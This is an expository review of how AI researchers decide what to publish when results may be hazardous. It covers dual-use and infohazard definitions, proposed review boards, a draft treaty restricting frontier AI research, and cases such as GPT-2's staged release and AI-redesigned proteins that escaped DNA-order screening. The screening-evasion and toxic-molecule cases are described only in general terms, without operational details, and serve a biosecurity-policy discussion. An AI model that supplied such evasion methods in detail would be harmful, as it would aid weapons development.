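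The survey also tested a draft definition of dual use as any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of the respondents, 56% agreed with it, but many wanted to know what counted as a "task" or as "harmful". The final version is "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". Artefacts include code, data and models. The definition excludes unintended harm, such as gender bias in machine translation. It also excludes work whose main purpose is already harmful, and Kaffee and colleagues put software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend in this category.

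Like the DURC definition, this one covers only harm from misuse of the research, so it excludes a method that merely speeds up AI development. It differs from DURC in setting no minimum for the size or likelihood of the harm.

The same gap affects the checklist that Kaffee and colleagues wanted conferences to add to their existing forms. It has eight questions:

- whether the authors explained the intended use of what they made
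- whether companies or governments could use it for surveillance
- whether it has military applications
- whether someone could use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups
- whether someone could use it to manipulate people, for instance through disinformation
- whether the authors used any available resources to limit misuse
- whether their institution trained them in the ethics of misuse
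- whether its ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it

Almost anyone who builds a language model would have to answer yes to all four questions about misuse, so the answers cannot separate a worrying paper from an ordinary one, although writing them may make an author think. Kaffee and colleagues recognised a different problem with the question about ethics boards. In machine learning, these boards usually examine projects with human subjects or annotators and rarely consider wider effects on society. The team presented the checklist as a starting point for discussion and attached no penalty to a bad answer.

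### Review boards and conference rules

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed that each leading AI laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, partly modelled on the NSABB. The board would have at least one member from each of the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams, and could consult outsiders. Before the laboratory published a paper or shared a model, the board would recommend full release, release with changes, or no release. Each laboratory would decide whether the recommendation was binding.

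Under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, members of a company's review board would read the abstract, skim the paper and exempt most work at once. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and at about that rate they expected a board to examine only 3 to 10 decisions fully. They left the minimum review time as "X weeks", but gave two weeks as an example deadline. They also encouraged researchers to approach the board while a project was still an idea. A member who knew that the company's leaders were keen to publish might fear retaliation for objecting. Their main remedy was for the leaders to support the board, which offers little protection if the leaders are the ones who would retaliate.

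Wasil and colleagues would also have researchers fill in a questionnaire about misuse, long-term catastrophic risks, alternatives to full disclosure, and whether publication would intensify the race between laboratories. The concern about a race comes from the infohazard tradition, while the board is modeled on a committee in biology. Including this concern means the board could object to a paper that nobody would misuse.

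"Responsive release" is a proposal for researchers who fear losing credit for a discovery. A team would write up a dangerous finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository with a note explaining why it was withheld. The team would publish when another team published something similar, or could choose to publish after a set time. The physicist Robert Hooke did much the same when he announced his law of springs as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had found it first. The scheme gives cautious researchers some reward for waiting, though they would probably have to share citations with the second team. But the least cautious team still decides when the finding becomes public, as in the unilateralist's curse, and the cautious team's paper then confirms the finding.

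Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and other groups, made six recommendations for the wider field in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Two are for individual researchers, who should report in their papers what the work adds, why they did it, its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and should discuss those consequences openly. Two are for research leaders, who should review possible harms early in a project and commend people who point them out. The last two are for conferences and journals, which should judge how well authors discuss consequences and set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

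Partnership on AI wanted peer reviewers to assess only how well a paper discussed its dangers, and a panel from several disciplines to assess the dangers themselves. It separated the two tasks because authors would soon stop describing dangers if reviewers rejected papers for them. The panel would look for ways to publish the work in some form, such as removing details, releasing it in stages or limiting access to the code. The organisation also encouraged researchers to consider an advisory body like the NSABB, but pointed out that a US body could not cover a global field and that the NSABB had reversed its own advice on the flu research.

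In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) listed five questions the field would have to answer: what forms release can take, when to use each, what process should govern the choice, who should take part, and who should manage and fund it all. They did not propose a particular body. Biology and computer security had institutions for these matters. Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that similar institutions for AI might even protect openness, because a laboratory could no longer use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

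The companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, suggested borrowing a system from the university boards that protect human research subjects. These boards sort proposals into those that are exempt, need a quick look or need a full review, which would suit a field where most papers are harmless. The paper also recommended a shared system for vetting people who ask for sensitive models, because researchers were vetting people themselves, often by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

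In computer security, researchers who find a flaw customarily warn the software's developer before publishing it. This practice is harder to apply to AI research. Partnership on AI noted that it is unclear whom to warn about a method for making realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human eyesight rather than in anyone's program.

Conferences have done the most to put these ideas into practice. In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist that covers effects on society. According to Wasil and colleagues, it also established an Ethics Review Board to evaluate the risks of submitted papers. The main computational linguistics conferences had made ethics statements mandatory by 2023, but Kaffee and colleagues found that the existing checklists did not cover dual use.

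| Body | Members | Powers | Timing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Risk Review Board | Staff from the laboratory's safety, governance and security teams | Recommends release, changes or no release; binding only if the laboratory chooses | Before publication, and ideally from the start of a project | None stated |
| Early review by research leaders | Managers and supervisors, with outside advice | Can redirect a project | From the first ideas | None stated |
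| Separate risk review at a conference or journal | Experts from several disciplines | Can seek changes, delay or restrict a paper | After submission | The venue declines to publish |
| NeurIPS ethics review, as set up by 2021 | An Ethics Review Board | Evaluates the risks of submitted papers | After submission | At most, rejection by the conference |

None of these bodies can fine anyone or take away a grant. If a conference rejects a paper, the author can submit it elsewhere or post it online.

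### Where biological review does not fit AI

The 2014 DURC policy listed 15 agents and toxins for biologists, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Partnership on AI suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, like those laboratories use to decide how to handle different microbes. It proposed extra scrutiny for, among other things, work that makes an activity vastly more scalable, imitates people, threatens human rights or departs radically from the usual designs. These are reasonable warning signs, but they are much vaguer than the name of a bacterium. The 2026 US policy dropped its list of agents, so a review system can operate without one, but it then has to rely on judgements about which experts often disagree.

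AI results are also hard to classify one at a time. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* describes a "composition problem", in which two results that look harmless become dangerous when combined, and a "slow drip problem", in which a field advances in steps so small that no single paper crosses the threshold for concern. Biologists face both problems, but a microbe stays in its category until someone changes it. An unchanged AI method can become more dangerous because someone else has published the missing part or computing power has become cheaper.

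A general method is harder to review because it has no single misuse. A system that converses convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them, and researchers cannot develop one ability without the other. Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledged that this makes AI projects difficult to review at the start, but they thought early review could still identify some not worth pursuing. Partnership on AI advised authors to discuss only what their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the general risks. It expected less from papers far from any application, such as one on a new way of adjusting a model during training, because their possible consequences are too numerous to trace.

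This keeps the paperwork manageable, but it may require the least discussion of consequences in papers on general training methods, which are the papers that most worry people who fear faster AI progress. The questionnaire from Wasil and colleagues handles these papers better because its question about racing does not depend on a particular application. But its users would have to estimate how much a paper speeds up the field, and infohazard decisions are so uncertain because no one can measure that.

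Dual-use review would be hard to enforce on AI companies. US biologists obey the dual-use rules because they could otherwise lose federal grants, but companies that build leading AI models with investors' money have no such grants to lose. Even in biology, the 2026 ban exempts most purely computational work. Some funders have set their own conditions. In 2021 the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence required ethics-board approval before any project it funded could begin, as Wasil and colleagues reported. This works for academics who want the money. For companies, Wasil and colleagues relied on the laboratories' own commitment, although they said that an outside body or binding regulation could take over later. Grinbaum and Adomaitis offered no substitute for grant conditions and accepted that any scheme would lack "teeth".

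Partnership on AI put more faith in conferences and journals, because researchers need publications to get jobs and funding. But AI researchers usually post a paper online before a conference has decided on it, so a reviewer can withhold only the conference's approval. Partnership on AI recognised that some AI research bypasses peer review completely, and it proposed reviewing projects earlier, inside the institution, and asking authors to discuss consequences wherever they publish. The proposal from Wasil and colleagues is stronger on this point because a laboratory's own board can act before a preprint appears, although it would not cover researchers whose employers have no board.

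Rules at different institutions can also conflict. In one hypothetical example from Partnership on AI, a team withholds its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires authors to share their data rejects the paper. In another, a laboratory delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. The cautious researcher is worse off in both cases, which is a good reason for conferences and laboratories to agree on common rules.

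The last difficulty is speed. Other researchers would have found the interpretability method in the earlier example within 60 days, so a review that took the 90 days allowed by the 2026 US policy would have finished a month after the decision stopped mattering. A review that slow in effect withholds the result without anyone deciding to. Partnership on AI warned that processes slower than the research would cause resentment. The two-week deadline suggested for laboratory boards seems much more workable, but boards can meet it only because their reviewers are insiders who already understand the work, and insiders are more likely to share the author's blind spots and the company's interests.

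### Proposals for governments to restrict AI research

Governments could overcome some of these weaknesses by law, and United States nuclear law is an extreme precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons and materials was secret from the moment anyone produced it, a doctrine called "born secret". A 1954 act let private organisations do nuclear research if they had a licence, which required security clearance. Wasil and colleagues named the doctrine as one inspiration for their boards, but they did not ask the government to apply it to AI.

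Export controls are a milder tool, and some cover technical data as well as goods. But they generally exempt basic research and anything already in the public domain. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that this may give companies a reason to publish, since publication can exempt their technology from control. A government that relied on export law to keep AI methods secret might therefore encourage some companies to release them.

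Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of MIRI's technical governance team, proposed something much stricter in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they thought might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The agreement would bind everyone, whereas MIRI had once asked only its own researchers to keep their results private.

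The agreement would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms allow developers to build a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also wanted to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to enforce, such as methods for training one model on many scattered computers, which inspectors would struggle to find.

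*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with an agreement restricting AI research. The agreement divides restricted research into banned work and "controlled" work, which may continue under supervision. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models but would have to stop research on more capable ones. Researchers doing controlled work might have to register their plans in advance and submit their papers for review before publication. These are two of the 28 measures the paper lists, which also include rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors, AI systems that screen a laboratory's code, search warrants and sting operations.

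Enforcement would be difficult because researchers could make many discoveries without breaking the agreement's limits on computing. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10²¹ operations. Monitoring would begin at ten times that many operations, and the agreement would allow up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Scher replies that ideas which work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the most capable systems would still need enough chips to attract attention.

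The law would also deter people, since violators could plausibly go to prison. Scher guessed that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but called the figure speculative. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people now have the necessary skills, which makes them easier to monitor. Monitoring would get harder as AI systems took over more of the research, because software is easy to copy and far easier to hide than a team of scientists.

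The threshold for harm in MIRI's proposed agreement comes from the infohazard tradition. A result counts as dangerous if it brings superintelligence nearer, even if nobody misapplies it, which makes it a development hazard in Bostrom's terms. The review process is closer to DURC, since officials review plans and papers under written rules and researchers cannot rely on their own judgement alone. But the agreement would apply to everyone in the participating countries and would stop a whole line of work, whereas DURC rules bind people who accept public money and let most of the research they cover continue with precautions.

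This combination avoids the main weakness of each tradition because it would cover private companies that refuse grants and harmful results whose harm is indirect. It also gives officials very broad powers over a very broad category of research. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create openings for authoritarian abuse, but they thought the present course carried greater risks of both extinction and authoritarianism. They also acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not yet exist.

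Scher did not specify which research governments should prohibit. Governments would have to decide this before anyone could enforce an agreement, and some of the hardest cases would come from alignment research. For example, an inspector could have classed RLHF as either alignment or capabilities research.

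## How particular AI publication decisions were made

MIRI's agreement is still a draft, so AI researchers with a worrying result have mostly had to decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI did this publicly in 2019, and several other developers copied parts of its approach.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. The company published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It withheld the three larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news,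 impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam.

OpenAI made the decision itself after asking several outsiders to comment on a draft of the announcement. It called the partial release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. No software patch could make the public less willing to believe fake text, so the delay could only give people time to study the problem and become more sceptical.

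OpenAI was worried about misuse of GPT-2 rather than about speeding up AI. It remarked that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole, but did not suggest that slower progress might be desirable. A researcher who feared acceleration would have worried more about the technical paper than about the trained model. On the first day, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-2 was essentially its previous model with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much data, which gave competitors a strong hint about what to try next.

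*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version came out in May 2019, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions, a form of managed access, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Each agreement took a lot of negotiation. The partners studied whether readers believed the model's text, whether software could detect it, how extremists might use it and what biases it had.

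In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the version with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

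This reasoning has a weakness in any staged release. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one may never see an increase large enough to make it stop, even if the total increase would have worried it at the start. Here, the last step added only 0.19 points, but the last two together added 0.84.

OpenAI also watched online forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had done so. It attributed the discussion to media coverage of the original announcement. Much of that coverage was about OpenAI's refusal to release the model, so the precaution may itself have been an attention hazard. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe than people on public forums.

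Other people could already build models similar to GPT-2. Students at Brown University released one, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. (He later ran Conjecture and oversaw its infohazard policy.) Withholding his version could not keep such a model private once the Brown group had published theirs, an example of the unilateralist's curse. By November, larger language models were available. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

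Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention, and some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Few people had yet made a careful case for releasing the model, so its author made one, without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

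Crootof (2019), a law professor who had commented on OpenAI's draft, took the suspicion of OpenAI's motives seriously in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. She used the term "pretext problem" for the possibility that an organisation overstates a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She suggested that developers say what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI had largely done this, but she thought it had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. She listed ten factors for future decisions, including how permanent the harm would be, whether its victims would find out about it, and what people would lose if the research stayed private. Her list also covers accidents and slow changes to society, which the DURC definition leaves out.

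Several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the largest version of Grover, a similar language model. But a staged release works only if the developer can keep unreleased models private. In 2022, before releasing the model itself, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

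It is hard to say whether OpenAI was right to delay the release. It found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, but that could mean either that the danger had been exaggerated or that the most capable culprits were good at hiding. The delay produced research on how people might misuse the model, and it did fairly little harm because OpenAI eventually released everything most users wanted.

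### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxic molecules

The researchers in the next case wanted to publicise a danger. Drug companies use AI models to propose new molecules and to predict which ones would be poisonous, so that they can avoid the poisonous ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes what happened when the researchers had such a system look for toxic molecules instead. Some of the team worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. They had been thinking about misuse because a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited them to a conference on the security risks of new technology, according to Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (2022).

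The team ran the experiment entirely on a computer. A malicious reader could learn from the paper mainly that the approach worked, and the team could not warn anyone without revealing this. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was both an idea hazard and an attention hazard. But the team described the problem as "dual use", and it wanted attention from other drug developers. In *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), King's College London, where Lentzos worked, called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that had not considered how others might repurpose their technology.

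NIH helped fund the research, but the DURC rules almost certainly did not apply, because the team handled none of the listed agents or toxins. The researchers and the journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, therefore decided whether to publish. The journal thanked two peer reviewers by name.

Some readers thought the threat was overblown. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair challenge to the paper's practical importance. A poisoner can choose from known substances, and a molecule designed on a computer is harmless until a chemist makes it. If this criticism is right, the paper was less dangerous to publish than it seemed, but its warning was also less urgent.

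### The argument over interpretability research

Alignment researchers have argued for much longer about whether to publish work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a model produce its answers. They hope to use it to check whether a model is safe, but some fear that people who understand their models better will also build more powerful ones. Nobody in this dispute expects a criminal to misuse the findings.

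In December 2022, a paper gave the critics a concrete example. It proposed a language model design called H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", whose designers said that earlier interpretability research by Anthropic had inspired them. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word in a text with every other word, so the work for a text of *n* words grows in proportion to *n*². With H3, it grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. Going from 1,000 words to 100,000 therefore multiplies the work by 10,000 with attention, but only by about 170 with H3. A later design, Hyena, built on both H3 and the Anthropic research.

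*Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, presented H3 as the first real-world evidence for a mostly theoretical worry that interpretability research could advance AI capabilities. One reader replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that none of these had been used in the best models. He did not think this settled the matter, because few new designs of any kind succeed, so a run of failures reveals little about how much damage one success might do. Another commenter answered that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and that many more people were trying to use it to improve capabilities.

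*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, which H3 had partly prompted, proposed "differential publishing", in which researchers would publish most findings widely but first show those with obvious uses for capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations. The post warned that a handful of decisions would probably account for most of the good or harm, so someone who has published five minor findings without causing harm should not conclude that a major one will be safe.

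The post also suggested that the more useful a finding is for alignment, the more useful it will be for capabilities. If so, differential publishing is in trouble. Take the earlier balance of days gained for alignment (*a*) against weighted days gained for capabilities (*w* × *c*). If *c* is always the same multiple *k* of *a*, the balance becomes:

balance = *a* × (1 − *w* × *k*)

The size of the discovery, *a*, no longer affects whether the balance is positive. Researchers should publish everything if *w* × *k* is less than 1 and nothing if it is more. Judging each paper separately makes sense only if *k* varies from one finding to the next and researchers can tell in advance which findings have a low *k*. One contributor to the post, who gave only the name Lucius, doubted that they could and expected them to find out years later, once others had worked out everything that could be done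 with the insight.

Lucius wanted alignment organisations to prepare for success by agreeing on confidentiality rules early, even if these rested only on honour. He thought interpretability would not be good enough for alignment until researchers could write a program by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2. He expected the knowledge needed to do this to carry a high risk of greatly advancing capabilities.

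Nate Soares of MIRI said that, if he could coordinate everyone, he would have interpretability researchers share their work freely with each other but not with the wider world, and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. He has argued that the field was probably not yet close to dangerous insights and that closing it too soon would harm it. He thought that keeping direct capabilities research private was far more urgent. His position is more moderate than MIRI's policy of keeping results private by default, because it depends on how far the field has advanced.

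Neel Nanda was against secrecy and thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. In his view, if a project's results would do harm, the researchers should probably have worked on something else. He thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models, but considered more distant effects too hard to predict. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that many methods that make models easier to understand also make them perform worse, which weakens the case for withholding those methods.

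Another argument for openness was that interpretability needs good software as well as good ideas, and software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it. One commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everybody could easily look inside their own models in five years' time. James Payor admired Anthropic's well-known research on "transformer circuits" but expected its publication to have been quite harmful, because it had inspired model designs such as Hyena. Nanda replied that the research had also drawn many people into interpretability, which could be a very large benefit.

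The participants had almost no data to settle this. One guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%, and that this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. His opponent agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought the ones under discussion would do more harm than good. They discussed the terms of a bet on whether machine-learning engineers would name any work by Chris Olah, who led much of Anthropic's interpretability research, among the ten most useful things to read.

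Researchers and their employers, rather than a committee, continued to decide what to publish, and interpretability research remained largely open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly set out the field's unsolved problems. Its co-authors included Nanda, Casper and staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some groups may still have withheld their most sensitive findings, as Soares and Lucius recommended.

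### Protein design and the screening of DNA orders

In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft discovered that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing safeguards failed to recognise them. Scientists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from specialist companies, which check orders against known threats. The redesigned versions were different enough from those threats to pass the checks. The team worked on computers and did not make the proteins. An official at the White House science office called the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a weakness that defenders do not yet know about.

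The Microsoft team followed the computer security custom of fixing a flaw before announcing it, and worked in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and government officials. In Microsoft Research's podcast about the project, Bruce Wittmann, one of its leaders, recalled that the main screening systems had a first fix within two weeks. The team then improved the fixes, tested them on a wider range of proteins, and told the industry's international consortium in July 2024. The improved systems caught more of the redesigned proteins, though the researchers did not claim to have solved the whole problem.

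Wittmann said the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others thought such information should never be public. The team withheld the most sensitive details from the manuscript it sent to *Science*, and the journal's peer reviewers then asked for some of them.

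The researchers asked what each piece of information would add for someone who already had the public tools. They concluded that the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones had escaped detection, and the complete software might make a wrongdoer's work easier. They put these into separate tiers and published much of the rest. As a result, the final paper of October 2025 contained considerably more than the version they had posted in December 2024. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said that biologists who had read vaguer warnings about AI found the paper more convincing because it included data.

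Alexanian works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit that controls access to the three tiers. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft Research explained that applicants must give their identity, employer and intended use, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. If IBBIS rejects a request, it gives its reasons and the applicant can reply. The arrangement also provides for making material public once it is no longer dangerous, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

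Officials in the H5N1 dispute never found anyone to run such a system. Microsoft found an organisation, IBBIS, and paid for an endowment so that the work could continue indefinitely. IBBIS is not completely independent, because Microsoft provided the money and an IBBIS staff member is an author of the paper. This matters less for checking ordinary applicants than it would if IBBIS had to decide whether Microsoft had withheld too much.

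Reviewers' differing attitudes to risk also affected the result. James Diggans, a co-author from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, described the review of the team's report in remarks recorded by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. He said the most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence because authors tend to remove information until everyone is satisfied. This is the veto form of the unilateralist's curse. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that reviewers would have to explain and defend their classifications.

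Some of the same researchers later worked with scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to examine the danger in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins as stand-ins. This is another way to limit what a study gives away, since researchers can test a method without creating anything dangerous.

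### What researchers held back in 2026

In a 2026 paper, researchers who measured how much language models help beginners with biology tasks left out operational details. They recognised that even their overall results might draw attention to a dangerous use of AI. The paper uses terms from both approaches, "dual-use" for the tasks in its title and Bostrom's "attention hazard" in its impact statement.

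The researchers who studied AI-driven computer worms that year sought more outside scrutiny than those behind the biology study. This makes sense because their paper described a way of attacking computers, while the biology study measured what people could already do with existing models.

Developers can also control access to a tool without giving their reasons. Biohub, which offers AI models for biology, requires scientists to fill in a *Request for Research Access* if they want to work with restricted search terms or genetic and protein sequences. A review may take up to 30 days. Biohub does not state on the form what makes a term or sequence too sensitive for general use, or on what grounds it might refuse a request. Applicants to IBBIS, by contrast, can find out why its committee rejected their request.

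### Whether the vocabulary changed the decisions

| Case | What the researchers held back | Who decided | Harm they feared | Vocabulary | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Larger versions, training code and dataset | OpenAI, with advice from outsiders and research partners | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Computer security | Full model released after nine months, with no strong evidence of misuse |
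| Toxic molecules (2022) | Not the main finding | The researchers and a journal | New chemical weapons | Dual use | Wide publicity, and a dispute over how real the threat was |
| Interpretability (from 2022) | Whatever each group thought too risky | Individual researchers and their employers | Faster progress in AI capabilities | Infohazards | The field stayed largely open |
| Protein design (2025) | Redesigned sequences, test results and software | The researchers and *Science*, with IBBIS controlling access | DNA orders that escape screening | Both | Paper published, with sensitive material under managed access |
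| Help for beginners in biology (2026) | Operational details | The researchers | Publicity for a dangerous use of AI | Both | Overall results published |

The choice of vocabulary mattered most in the interpretability dispute. The DURC definition does not cover interpretability findings, and researchers considered keeping them secret only because faster AI progress counts as a harm in the infohazard tradition. OpenAI did not consider faster progress a harm in 2019, and it published the GPT-2 paper, which showed competitors what larger models could do. If OpenAI had thought about GPT-2 the way many alignment researchers later thought about interpretability, it might well have withheld the paper and worried less about the model.

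In the protein case, the choice between the two terms probably made little difference. Microsoft Research calls the sensitive material an "information hazard" and recommends its approach as a model for "dual-use research of concern" in other fields. Either term would have drawn attention to the same danger, which was that someone could use the results to get round a safeguard. The plan worked because IBBIS was willing to check applicants and *Science* was willing to publish a paper with some of its data held elsewhere.

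Microsoft's team took the idea of confidential fixes from computer security, and based its checks of applicants on those that DNA suppliers already carry out on their customers. It did not take its procedure from the US rules on DURC, and had no list of agents to consult or funding agency to approve a plan. A university could copy Microsoft's arrangements without choosing between the terms "information hazard" and "DURC", but it would still need an organisation to run them.

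Agreeing on a term does not settle how much to withhold, either. The experts Microsoft consulted all recognised that the details might be hazardous, but their advice ranged from publishing everything to publishing nothing. Diggans's shared vocabulary would help only if it included agreed levels of danger, so that a reviewer who wanted to remove a passage had to say how much easier the passage would make an attack.

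These cases are also a biased sample, because in each one the researchers made their choice public. If a laboratory decided that a result was too dangerous even to mention, outsiders would not know about the decision, let alone whether arguments about infohazards or dual use had influenced it.
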